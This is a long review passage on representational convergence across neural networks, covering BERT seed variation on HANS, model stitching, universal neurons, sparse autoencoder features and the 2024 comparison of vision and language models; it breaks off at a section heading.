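Different mechanisms still led to the same correct answers on the arithmetic tasks, but they may not on language tasks. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and further trained 100 copies of it on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

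On new MNLI pairs, the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and any two gave the same label 93.1 per cent of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test they had built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The table shows accuracy on pairs for which this assumption gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

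| First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
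| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Across all five types together, the copies scored between 5 and 55 per cent. Some had apparently learned to use word order and others mostly had not, but the standard test did not reveal this difference. However, the copies were fairly consistent on the other main categories of HANS, and they all failed on the passive sentences in the last row.

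These are differences in behaviour, and a copy that ignores word order may still represent it somewhere. There is also some evidence of a difference in the weights. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that handled these sentences relatively well and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which pictures training error as height over all possible weights. A path from one group to the other therefore has to cross a ridge of higher error.

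McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well and that a network learns one of them by chance. They contrast this with children, who arrive at similar grammars despite hearing very different sentences. As remedies, they propose building stronger biases into the models and using training data that cover more constructions. Agreement that depends on built-in biases would be weaker evidence for natural abstractions.

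### Whether size removes the differences

All these networks are small by current standards, and larger models might differ less. Kumar and colleagues discuss one case that seems to fit. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three out of three trials, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in three out of three. They take this as a sign that GPT-3 had separate mechanisms for adding different things. GPT-4 did not make the mistake. As they point out, it may have acquired a single mechanism for addition, or it may have kept several and seen enough examples to get each of them right. The skull example shows that perfect output is compatible with either. The inference from GPT-3's errors is also weak, since a single general mechanism could fail on animals if the model passed it the wrong numbers.

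Other results do not show that the differences disappear as networks get larger. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports training two sizes of BERT further, 1,000 times each, on a small set of sentence pairs. After allowing for the limited size of the test set, the estimated standard deviation in accuracy between runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. This provides little evidence about internal mechanisms, because it measures variation on an ordinary test and large models can be unstable when trained further on little data. In the experiments of Zhong and colleagues, extra width moved the boundary between the clock and pizza algorithms but did not remove it, and deeper networks were more likely to use non-circular representations. Wider image classifiers score as more similar to one another, but this does not settle the matter,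 because the scores give little weight to features that rarely occur.

Kumar and colleagues expect more data to help mainly where examples are plentiful. Where examples are scarce, as at the frontier of knowledge, training does less to push a network towards one general mechanism, so they expect fractured representations to persist however large the model is. The BERT copies fit this expectation, since they agreed on sentences like those in their training set and diverged on constructions poorly represented in it.

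## Agreement in early, middle and late layers

Li and colleagues paired single units across networks and found that two networks can agree closely in one layer and poorly in another. Such results depend heavily on which similarity score is used, so several groups have tried a more practical test. They join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and check whether the combined network still works.

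### Joining two networks

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced a method called model stitching for image classifiers. The method cuts two trained networks after the same layer, then joins the first part of one (the sender) to the remaining part of the other (the receiver) through a small connecting layer. The original weights stay frozen, and only the connecting layer is trained, on labelled images, to make the joined network classify them correctly. In a convolutional network, the connecting layer is a bank of linear filters, so it can do little more than mix and rescale the sender's outputs.

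Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet as the receiver, which by itself mislabels 43 per cent of ImageNet's validation images. One sender was also trained on ImageNet, another on Places (a collection of scene photographs), and a third on a mixture of the two. The table gives the joined networks' error on ImageNet.

| Cut after | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on both | Sender trained on Places |
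|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

When Lenc and Vedaldi passed the sender's outputs to the receiver without a trained connection, the error exceeded 99 per cent. With one, the first two layers were almost interchangeable, whatever the sender's training data. The fifth layer of the Places network was a much worse substitute, with an error of 65 per cent, which is still far better than guessing among a thousand categories.

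The early-layer result fits what researchers see when they display a network's first filters as images. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) note in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* that convolutional networks with many different architectures and tasks learn filters that resemble Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a patch of light and dark stripes that responds most strongly to edges of one orientation. If two networks have such filters at slightly different angles, a linear layer can roughly convert one set of filter outputs into the other.

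Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned the method into a measurement. They define the stitching penalty at layer $\ell$ as the extra error that the joined network makes compared with the intact receiver:

$$\text{penalty}_\ell = \min_{s}\, \mathcal{L}\left(B_{>\ell} \circ s \circ A_{\le \ell}\right) - \mathcal{L}(B),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on test images, $s$ the connecting layer, and $\circ$ means that the part on the right runs first. For networks that differed only in their random seed, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at every layer. This held for several convolutional designs and for a vision Transformer.

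Self-supervised networks learn without labels, for example by learning to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same photograph. Bansal and colleagues then stitched the front layers of such networks into a network trained on ImageNet's labels, and the penalty stayed within about 5 points at every layer. As a control, they took the front layers from an untrained network with random weights, which gave high penalties, especially in the later layers.

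Linear CKA gave less consistent results. For a self-supervised and a supervised network trained on CIFAR-10, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues explain how the two measures can disagree. Adding a thousand units that carry only random noise to a layer lowers CKA, but the connecting layer can give the new units zero weight, so stitching measures only what the receiving network can use for its task.

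Agreement between networks with the same task need not decline steadily from front to back, since in some of these experiments performance suffered most for cuts in the middle layers. Bansal and colleagues saw this with senders trained on fewer pictures. They could train the first three and last three layers of a network on 5,000 images, freeze them, train the rest on the full set, and come within 2 points of the original accuracy. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports a similar pattern for small convolutional networks that differ only in their initial weights. With nearly every type of connecting layer, the penalty rose up to the third activation layer and fell at the last one.

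### What a successful stitch proves

Bansal and colleagues took low penalties as a sign that the networks had essentially equivalent representations. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) showed that networks can have low penalties even when they rely on entirely different information.

In one experiment the receiver had learned to recognise greyscale handwritten digits with 99.0 per cent accuracy. The sender had seen only plain patches of colour and had learned to tell them apart. Smith and colleagues trained the connecting layer to turn each colour into a particular digit, such as red into 0. The joined network then labelled the colour patches with 100 per cent accuracy, wherever they made the cut. In another test they replaced the sender with clusters of random vectors, one cluster per class, and fed these to an ImageNet classifier through a connecting layer.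 Accuracy was below 5 per cent at the first two cuts, 96.6 per cent at the third, and 100 per cent from the fourth on.

Some linear algebra shows why clusters are enough. Let $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ be the centres of the sender's clusters and $t_1, \dots, t_K$ points that the receiver's remaining layers assign to $K$ different classes. If the centres are linearly independent, which random vectors almost always are when there are more dimensions than clusters, then some matrix $S$ satisfies

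$$S\mu_k = t_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

An input in cluster $k$ with a small deviation $e$ from the centre lands at $t_k + Se$, close to the intended point. When Smith and colleagues widened the noise around the centres, making the clusters harder to separate, accuracy dropped. The mapping does not depend on what the clusters represent. They could stitch a digit network to itself so that it classified every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, and this worked best in the later layers.

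The first experiment by Smith and colleagues followed the usual procedure, so it avoids the objection that the connecting layer learned from inputs the receiver had never been meant to handle. It used coloured digits whose colour and shape both indicated the label, and a sender that relied on colour still passed as compatible with a receiver that relied on shape. Because both cues were present, the sender might have passed on some information about shape without using it, but the patches without digits rule out that explanation.

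A successful stitch shows only that the sender's layer distinguishes the inputs that the receiver's task requires it to distinguish, and that a simple map can convert its output into a form the receiver can use. How demanding this is depends on the layer. Near the output, the sender only needs to separate the classes, and made-up clusters are enough for that. Near the input, success shows that the sender has preserved the image. The clusters failed there, at least with the training they got, but an untrained network does comparatively well because a layer that has hardly processed an image still contains most of its detail.

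Failure to stitch is also ambiguous, since training may not have found a map that exists. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined late layers of small networks to much earlier layers of others with high accuracy, which suggests that the connecting layer gives the receiving network usable input without reproducing the input it normally gets. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error after stitching by the alignment of the two kernels, so good alignment implies good stitching, but the bound does not show the converse.

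*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) tries to repair the method. It attributes the failures to the test not checking for invariances, which are changes in an input that make no difference to a network. For example, a network that relies on shape should be largely unaffected by colour, but an ordinary stitch never checks this. The paper also criticises both usual ways of training the connection. Matching only the final answers is too lenient, because the connection can exploit quirks of the receiver. Matching the receiver's vectors directly is too strict, because it penalises differences that have no effect on the later layers. The paper proposes matching the receiver's internal steps from the cut to the next-to-last layer.

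### When agreement appears in training

Kapoor and colleagues compared the vectors directly instead of using stitching. They trained pairs of image classifiers on ImageNet from different seeds and fitted linear maps, rotations or one-to-one pairings of units between corresponding layers. They scored each fit by the correlation between the mapped vectors and the real ones. Agreement was highest in the first layers and declined with depth. They reported that it stayed above 0.5 even in the deeper layers, although the one-to-one pairings gave values as low as 0.20 in some layers. Linear maps did only slightly better than rotations, so most of the difference between two seeds is in orientation.

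Compared with untrained networks, training raised the average rotation score by 145 per cent in the first half of the layers and by 494 per cent in the second half. In the very first layers, it changed the score little and sometimes lowered it. Kapoor and colleagues explain that these layers compute a nearly linear function of the pixels before training, so the first layers of two untrained networks already match well.

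Most of the eventual agreement appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training images), long before accuracy levelled off. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that shared input statistics and architecture drive the agreement, rather than the final solution to the task. The timing is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a network sees more than a million labelled photographs in one pass through ImageNet and can learn a good deal about the labels from them. Kapoor and colleagues did not establish when within the epoch the agreement arose, and they concede that their scores may miss slower changes. They found the same timing in self-supervised networks, so labels are not necessary for it. But each of those networks was compared with one trained on the same objective, which leaves open how much the objective contributes.

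Kapoor and colleagues also tested the trained classifiers on 17 sets of unfamiliar images, including photographs with altered textures. The networks' early layers agreed about as well on these as on ordinary photographs, while their later layers agreed less. The later layers of two networks agreed most on the unfamiliar sets that both networks could still classify accurately, but agreement between early layers was barely related to accuracy.

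### A different profile in language models

Agreement between language models does not decline with depth in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues found high agreement at all layers between copies of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. Agreement peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of training text, then stayed level or fell slightly, while the model's predictions kept improving up to 300 billion tokens.

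Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared every layer of 24 language models with every layer of the others. The models came from five developers and had 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They ran the models on 2,048 web texts and measured agreement using mKNN with ten neighbours. Layers at the same relative depth in different models agreed more than layers at different depths, and the difference was statistically significant for every pair of models.

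In one of Wolfram and Schein's examples, a text about a climbing course, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (Google) shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six. Two random lists would share 0.05 on average. But layers 10 and 30 of Llama had no neighbours in common, so the two models agree at both depths, but on different neighbours. Many of the neighbours in the earlier layers were texts that ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Wolfram and Schein used the vector for the last word or word fragment of each text, which may favour such endings. They found no obvious common feature among the neighbours in the later layers.

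The pattern extends to a different architecture. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared Transformers with Mamba, a design that replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. At matching depths, 10,000 words and word fragments had largely the same nearest neighbours in both kinds of model. The overall shape of the representations differed, with a single direction dominating in the Transformers but not in Mamba. Pythia's nearest neighbours came to largely match Mamba's after about 4 per cent of Pythia's training, roughly when Kapoor and colleagues saw agreement between seeds peak. The overall shape of its representations settled much later.

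Whether language models agree most in their middle or later layers depends on the comparison. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) reports that agreement rises from 0.50 in the first block to 0.78 near the end, but it compares vectors that describe how a layer influences the output. Wolfram and Schein cite a 2020 comparison of earlier language models in which the early layers agreed most. Some apparent peaks may also come from reporting only the best-matching pair of layers, which inflates the score.

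The contrast with vision plausibly arises because the two kinds of network receive different inputs. Image networks all receive pixels, and neighbouring pixels are related in much the same way in most photographs. Language models receive fragments of words, which different developers split differently, and only later layers combine these fragments into representations that depend on the whole text.

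### Input statistics or training objective

A common explanation of the vision results is that early layers reflect the low-level statistics of the input, while late layers reflect the training objective. The claim about early layers has good support. Bansal and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with poorer labels, using either only "animal" and "object" or the usual ten classes with some or all labels replaced at random. They then stitched the early layers of these networks into a normally trained one. The first half of the layers worked as well as the normal network's own, even when half the labels were random. Only the layers trained on entirely random labels did worse. Early layers seem to need little guidance from the labels, although misleading labels can still harm them. The match between untrained networks shows that the architecture also contributes to the agreement.

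The second half is less secure. The Places network fits it, since its fifth layer transferred worst, but Places differs from ImageNet in its images as well as its labels. Networks with the same objective and different seeds also diverge most in their late layers, so the objective does not fully determine what those layers represent. Different objectives can also lead to similar late layers. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), networks with no training task in common had a CKA of about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6 when each had learned two or three tasks. Networks trained on a single task each agreed less, although they performed comparably well. These high scores should be interpreted cautiously, because *Dogs aren't Cars* reports that when the inputs span many categories, CKA mostly reflects agreement about the categories and is a poor measure of agreement about individual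 inputs.

The explanation predicts that language models will agree in their late layers, because nearly all of them learn to predict the next word. It does not explain why different models also pass through similar intermediate stages, since the training objective applies only to the output.

### Edges and objects

Agreement on edges is weak evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about high-level concepts. An edge may come close to being a natural latent on a small scale, since any stretch of a straight contour is enough to recover its direction, but networks could share every edge detector and still divide the world into objects quite differently. The first layers of untrained networks are also similar, which weakens the evidence further because those networks have not learned anything about the world.

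Late layers are the better place to look for such concepts, but agreement there is harder to interpret because people chose the categories that supervised classifiers learn. The self-supervised networks of Bansal and colleagues learned without labels, and their late layers still separate ImageNet's classes. This gives the hypothesis some support, since most of those classes are ordinary human concepts. However, stitching them to supervised networks does not show that both kinds of network recognise a dog by the same features. A concept of a dog that many learners share should still apply when the texture changes, but agreement between late layers weakened on unfamiliar images with altered textures. In the language models, the neighbouring texts that Llama and Gemma share in later layers look more promising than the endings about Twitter, but nobody has yet identified what those texts have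 in common, so we can't tell whether it is a concept that people use.

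## Matching single neurons and features across models

One way to learn which concepts models share is to find a component of one network that responds to one kind of thing, such as commas or dogs' faces, and look for its counterpart in other networks. This is a more direct test than comparing neighbours, which does not reveal the shared concepts. Researchers have tried it with single neurons and with features that a separate tool extracts from a whole layer.

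### Neurons that recur

The basic method is a larger-scale version of the one Li and colleagues used to pair units in 2015. It correlates the outputs, or activations, of neurons in two networks over many inputs. The candidate counterpart of neuron $i$ in one network is the neuron $j$ in the other with the highest correlation $\rho_{ij}$.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) applied this to eight vision models, five that analyse images and three that generate them. Some had learned from class labels, some from captions and some without labels. A generator produced 1,600 images, which the other models processed. The researchers kept a pair of neurons only if each was among the other's five best matches, and linked the pairs through the generator to find neurons that recurred across several models. After they merged near-duplicates, about 50 shared concepts typically remained, including object contours,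 a person's hand and the colour red. They could also use a matched pair to steer the generator. The top images for one neuron suggested that it responded to either red or hats, and images generated this way showed that it responded to red.

Fifty is a small number for networks with many thousands of neurons each, although the researchers built a separate list for each kind of image, such as one breed of dog. The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so even a weakly correlated pair can qualify if all the alternatives are worse.

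Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, added a threshold and a baseline. They compared five copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, that differed only in their random seed, using 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron $i$ in one copy, they calculated an excess correlation over the set $M$ of the four other copies:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{\,m}\right).$$

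The first term is the best correlation with any neuron in copy $m$. The second is the best correlation with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer of $m$. The mixtures carry much the same information as the neurons, so the difference measures how much better real neurons match than arbitrary directions do.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a cut-off they admit is arbitrary. By this measure, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3 per cent) were universal, compared with 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160m and 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small. These shares are low for networks with the same architecture and training data, but features may still recur across groups of neurons, as with the unmatched units of Li and colleagues.

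The neurons that did recur were often easy to describe. Many respond to one word or word fragment. Eighteen of the 26 English letters have a universal neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to words beginning with it. Others respond to a comma in the previous token, a position in the text, plurals, negation, or places in Canada or Japan. In later layers, most universal neurons raise or lower the probability of a group of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years. Letters, commas and positions are regularities of written text, so the recurrence of neurons for them is only weak evidence of shared concepts of the world, and the neurons for places are better evidence.

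*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more numerous, and over 80 per cent of them remained universal at later stages. Disabling them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

### What happens in larger models

An overlapping team later extended the work on Rosetta neurons to language models of up to 30 billion weights and vision models of up to 5 billion. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted two neurons as matched only if each was the other's best match. They found that the number of matched neurons grows as a power of the total number, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so the matched share is about 40 per cent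 of the smaller model's. Untrained networks produced few matches, and their number did not grow systematically with size, so having more candidates does not by itself explain the trend.

Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a model of competition for neurons. They rank features by importance and assume that importance falls off as $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. Let $s_r$ measure how cleanly some single neuron isolates feature $r$ from all the others. A network with $N$ neurons then solves

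$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. At the optimum, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that receives any. This gives $1+s_r = (r_0/r)^\beta$ up to a cut-off rank $r_0$ and no isolation beyond it. Substituting this into the budget gives $r_0 \propto N^{1/\beta}$, so the observed exponents correspond to a $\beta$ of roughly 1.4 to 2.

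The model also predicts that as networks grow, matched neurons come closer to representing a single feature while the rest still mix several, and the measurements are consistent with this. But the model assumes that two networks trained on the same data distribution have the same ranked list of features. So it can explain why shared features show up in single neurons, but not why networks share them.

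In larger Pythia models, more of the matched neurons respond to specialised material such as code and mathematics, even though all the models learned from the same data. One matched neuron identified JavaScript functions in a collection of code in several programming languages almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and completeness) of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09. This is a single case, but it suggests that large networks share some narrow categories as well as basic features such as letters and edges.

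### Features from a learned dictionary

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in its activation space and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_k$ and rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few of them,

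$$h \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and the strengths $z_k$ are zero for most features on any given input. Training minimises the error of this approximation while keeping the number of active features small.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired each feature in one language model with the feature in another whose activations correlated most with its own. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs that shared none of their five most strongly activating tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. Usually about 20 per cent of the pairs remained. They then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in both models. For example, if the features for "king" and "queen" were close together in one model,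 their counterparts would also be close together in the other.

Features from the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had a similarity of 0.70 under a variant of canonical correlation analysis that ignores directions with little variance, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings. The two sets of features therefore match fairly well after a linear transformation, but the distances between features agree only weakly. Some groups of features on a single topic also matched. In two Pythia models, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings. For features about countries in two Gemma models, the score was not reliably above chance.

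Lan and colleagues chose the pairs by their activations and tested them on the directions $d_k$, so the result is not circular. But it covers only the pairs that passed the filters, and requiring a shared word favours features that already respond to similar text. Picking the best of thousands of candidates also inflates agreement, especially for rare features. The Pythia comparison used 30,000 tokens, and two features that each fired once in that sample, on the same token, would correlate perfectly. Each main comparison also paired models from the same developer, which is a narrow test of whether different networks share features.

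### Several dictionaries for one network

The low share of surviving pairs might mean that the models have different features, or that the autoencoders described the same features differently. To measure the second effect, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations of the same network, in the same order, and changed only the autoencoder's random seed (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*).

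"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compared dictionaries trained on the same model from different random seeds, using the best one-to-one pairing of their features. A pair counted as shared if its two detecting vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction) and its two directions $d_k$ did too. The shared fraction was 42 per cent for Pythia-160m, with about 32,000 features per dictionary, and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features appeared in no other. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in another dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

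How the autoencoder is trained affects the shared fraction. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, and longer training increased the overlap. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total strength of the active features instead of fixing their number, was more stable across seeds, and earlier work with smaller dictionaries of that type had found that over 90 per cent of features were shared. Using the same seed may also have increased the overlap measured in some comparisons between dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, were trained from the same seed. Lan and colleagues took their Gemma 2 dictionaries from this collection, but the layers they compared differ in width, which may limit the effect.

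A mismatch between the dictionaries of two networks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often dictionaries of the same network mismatch. Suppose two dictionaries of one network share 42 per cent of their features, and dictionaries of two different networks, matched by the same rule, share 40 per cent. Then nearly all of the mismatch between the two networks' dictionaries comes from the method used to build them.

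Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give a reason why sparse autoencoders don't produce a single correct list of features. A canonical list would be unique, complete and made up of indivisible features. They moved features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, which showed that it was incomplete. Others duplicated what it already had and worked only as replacements. They also trained a second autoencoder on the first one's feature directions, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

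The pressure to describe each input with few features explains this. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one, so training favours it if there is room. The two dictionaries have no feature in common, yet either description determines the other. By the standard Wentworth and Lorell use for latents, they carry the same information, but counting matched features would miss this. The example also shows a problem with reading human concepts off a network, because the dictionary doesn't show whether the network's own unit is "blue" or "blue square".

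In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with about 16,000 features each. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them or in almost none. Removing stable features impaired the reconstruction of activations and the prediction of the next token much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their firing less often. Unstable features more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

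The unstable features were not random either. Together they spanned similar subspaces in different dictionaries, which suggests that the autoencoders divided up the same region in different ways. These subspaces took up roughly 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions and would overlap considerably by chance, so the overlap alone is weak evidence. Better evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary did almost as well on another.

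### One dictionary for several models

Training one dictionary on several models avoids having to match features afterwards. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* for three vision models: DinoV2, trained without labels; SigLIP, trained on images with text; and a vision Transformer trained on ImageNet's labels. At each training step, they picked one model at random, encoded its activations as a list of feature strengths and used that list to reconstruct the activations of all three.

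Of the 6,144 features, over a thousand fired about equally often in every model. Because features can fire equally often on different images, Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often each feature fired in all three models on the same patch of an image. For roughly the hundred most important features, this happened 50 to 80 per cent of the times they fired, and the rate was lower for the rest. Some features fired only in DinoV2, including several for lines that converge towards a vanishing point.

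Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that joint training favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct three models' activations reduces the error more than one that helps with a single model. Between 23 and 38 per cent of the joint features, depending on the model, had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5 in a dictionary trained on that model alone. The researchers conclude that joint training finds concepts that separate training can miss. But the instability that Paulo and Belrose measured could also leave many features unmatched. The baseline was a set of random vectors, which produced no matches, but a second dictionary trained on the same model would have been more informative.

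Crosscoders, a related tool, also give each feature a separate direction in every model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) explains that researchers classify features by the relative lengths of these directions. A feature counts as specific to one model if its direction is long in that model and close to zero in the other. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that standard crosscoders are biased towards shared features, and tries to correct this by reserving a tenth of the dictionary for model-specific ones. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, warns that crosscoders can also make shared features look specific, because training can suppress a shared direction in one condition or split one mechanism across several features. It therefore trains a null crosscoder as a control, and requires the real one to find at least twice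 as many specific features as the null.

Even a feature whose match across models survives such controls may not correspond to a human concept. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that two networks could converge on a distinction for which humans have no adequate concept, and that researchers could locate and manipulate it without being able to say what it means. They present this as a possibility to investigate, not as a finding. Such a feature would support the hypothesis's claim that different learners find the same summaries, but count against its claim that those summaries are the ones humans use. Matching by correlation could find such a feature because it needs no human labels. Researchers describe the matched neurons afterwards, and Gurnee and colleagues could assign universal neurons to families only where a label from their tests of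 vocabulary, grammar and topic fitted.

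## The 2024 comparison of vision and language models

Most of the comparisons so far were between networks that take the same kind of input and were often trained on the same data. When such networks converge, they may only have learned the same quirks of a dataset. That explanation is less plausible when one network was trained only on images and the other only on text, because they share no training examples. The best-known experiment on convergence therefore compares vision models with language models.

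According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge on How They Encode Reality* (2026), the work began at MIT in early 2023, when Minyoung Huh, then a graduate student, started meeting regularly with Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola to discuss how scaling up a network might affect its representations. In 2024 they published a position paper at ICML, a machine learning conference. They surveyed earlier findings, argued for the Platonic representation hypothesis and added their own experiments.

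### Seventy-eight vision models

In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 existing vision models to test whether more capable models represent images more similarly. Many of these models had learned by contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of related images together and pushes those of unrelated images apart.

| Models | Architecture | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Vision Transformers, from very small to very large | Classifying labelled photographs, filling in hidden parts of images, learning without labels (DINO) or matching images with captions (CLIP) |
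| 49 | ResNet-18 | Contrastive, on 49 different sets of real or synthetic images |
| 11 | ResNet-50 | Contrastive, on ImageNet, Places and nine sets of synthetic images |
| 1 | ResNet-50 | None (random weights) |

They measured capability on the 19 classification tasks of VTAB, a benchmark of how well a vision model's representations transfer to new tasks. For each task, they froze the model and trained a linear classifier on its representations. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80 per cent of the best result among the 78 models. They then grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and averaged mKNN within each group, using ten neighbours and 1,000 photographs from Places.

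Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while those of weak models varied widely. Huh and colleagues summarized this by adapting the opening line of *Anna Karenina*: "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way". The result does not depend much on the choice of mKNN, since most of the other similarity scores they tried ranked the pairs of models in a similar order.

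The choice of models may explain part of the trend. Sixty of the 78 are contrastively trained ResNets that differ mainly in their training images, many of which are synthetic. The models trained on synthetic images probably make up many of the weaker ones, while the strong models have probably all seen large numbers of real photographs. Agreement could then rise with capability partly because the training data become more alike. The definition of capability also builds in some agreement, because two representations in which a linear classifier can separate the same classes already share some structure.

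### Scoring pictures against captions

A vision model and a language model can't take the same input, so for the second experiment Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, giving the pictures only to the vision model and the captions only to the language model. They explain on their project page that if the two models agree, the words "apple" and "orange" should be about as similar for the language model as pictures of the two fruits are for the vision model.

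The 2024 comparison represented each input by one vector per layer. For a picture, this was the class token, an extra vector that a vision Transformer uses to gather information about the whole image. For a caption, it was the average of the vectors of all its tokens. The vector of the last token alone, which Wolfram and Schein later used to compare language models, showed no strong agreement with vision. The 2024 comparison also cut off extreme values, because Transformers tend to produce a few very large numbers that would dominate the distances, and scaled every vector to the same length.

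The next step is to find each item's nearest neighbours, separately in each model. Suppose pair 12 is a picture of a lighthouse and its caption, and we look at three neighbours instead of ten. The vision model might place picture 12 closest to pictures 40 (another lighthouse), 77 (a factory chimney) and 512 (a church tower). The language model might place caption 12 closest to captions 40, 203 (a harbour) and 618 (an island). Only 40 is on both lists, so the score for this pair is 1/3. Here the vision model groups things by shape and the language model by setting, and both groupings are reasonable.

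Averaging over all the pairs gives the mKNN for one layer of each model. Since nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. They also included a version that joins the vectors of several layers end to end. Keeping the highest score slightly favours large models, because a model with more layers has more chances to score high.

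### Better language models agree more with vision models

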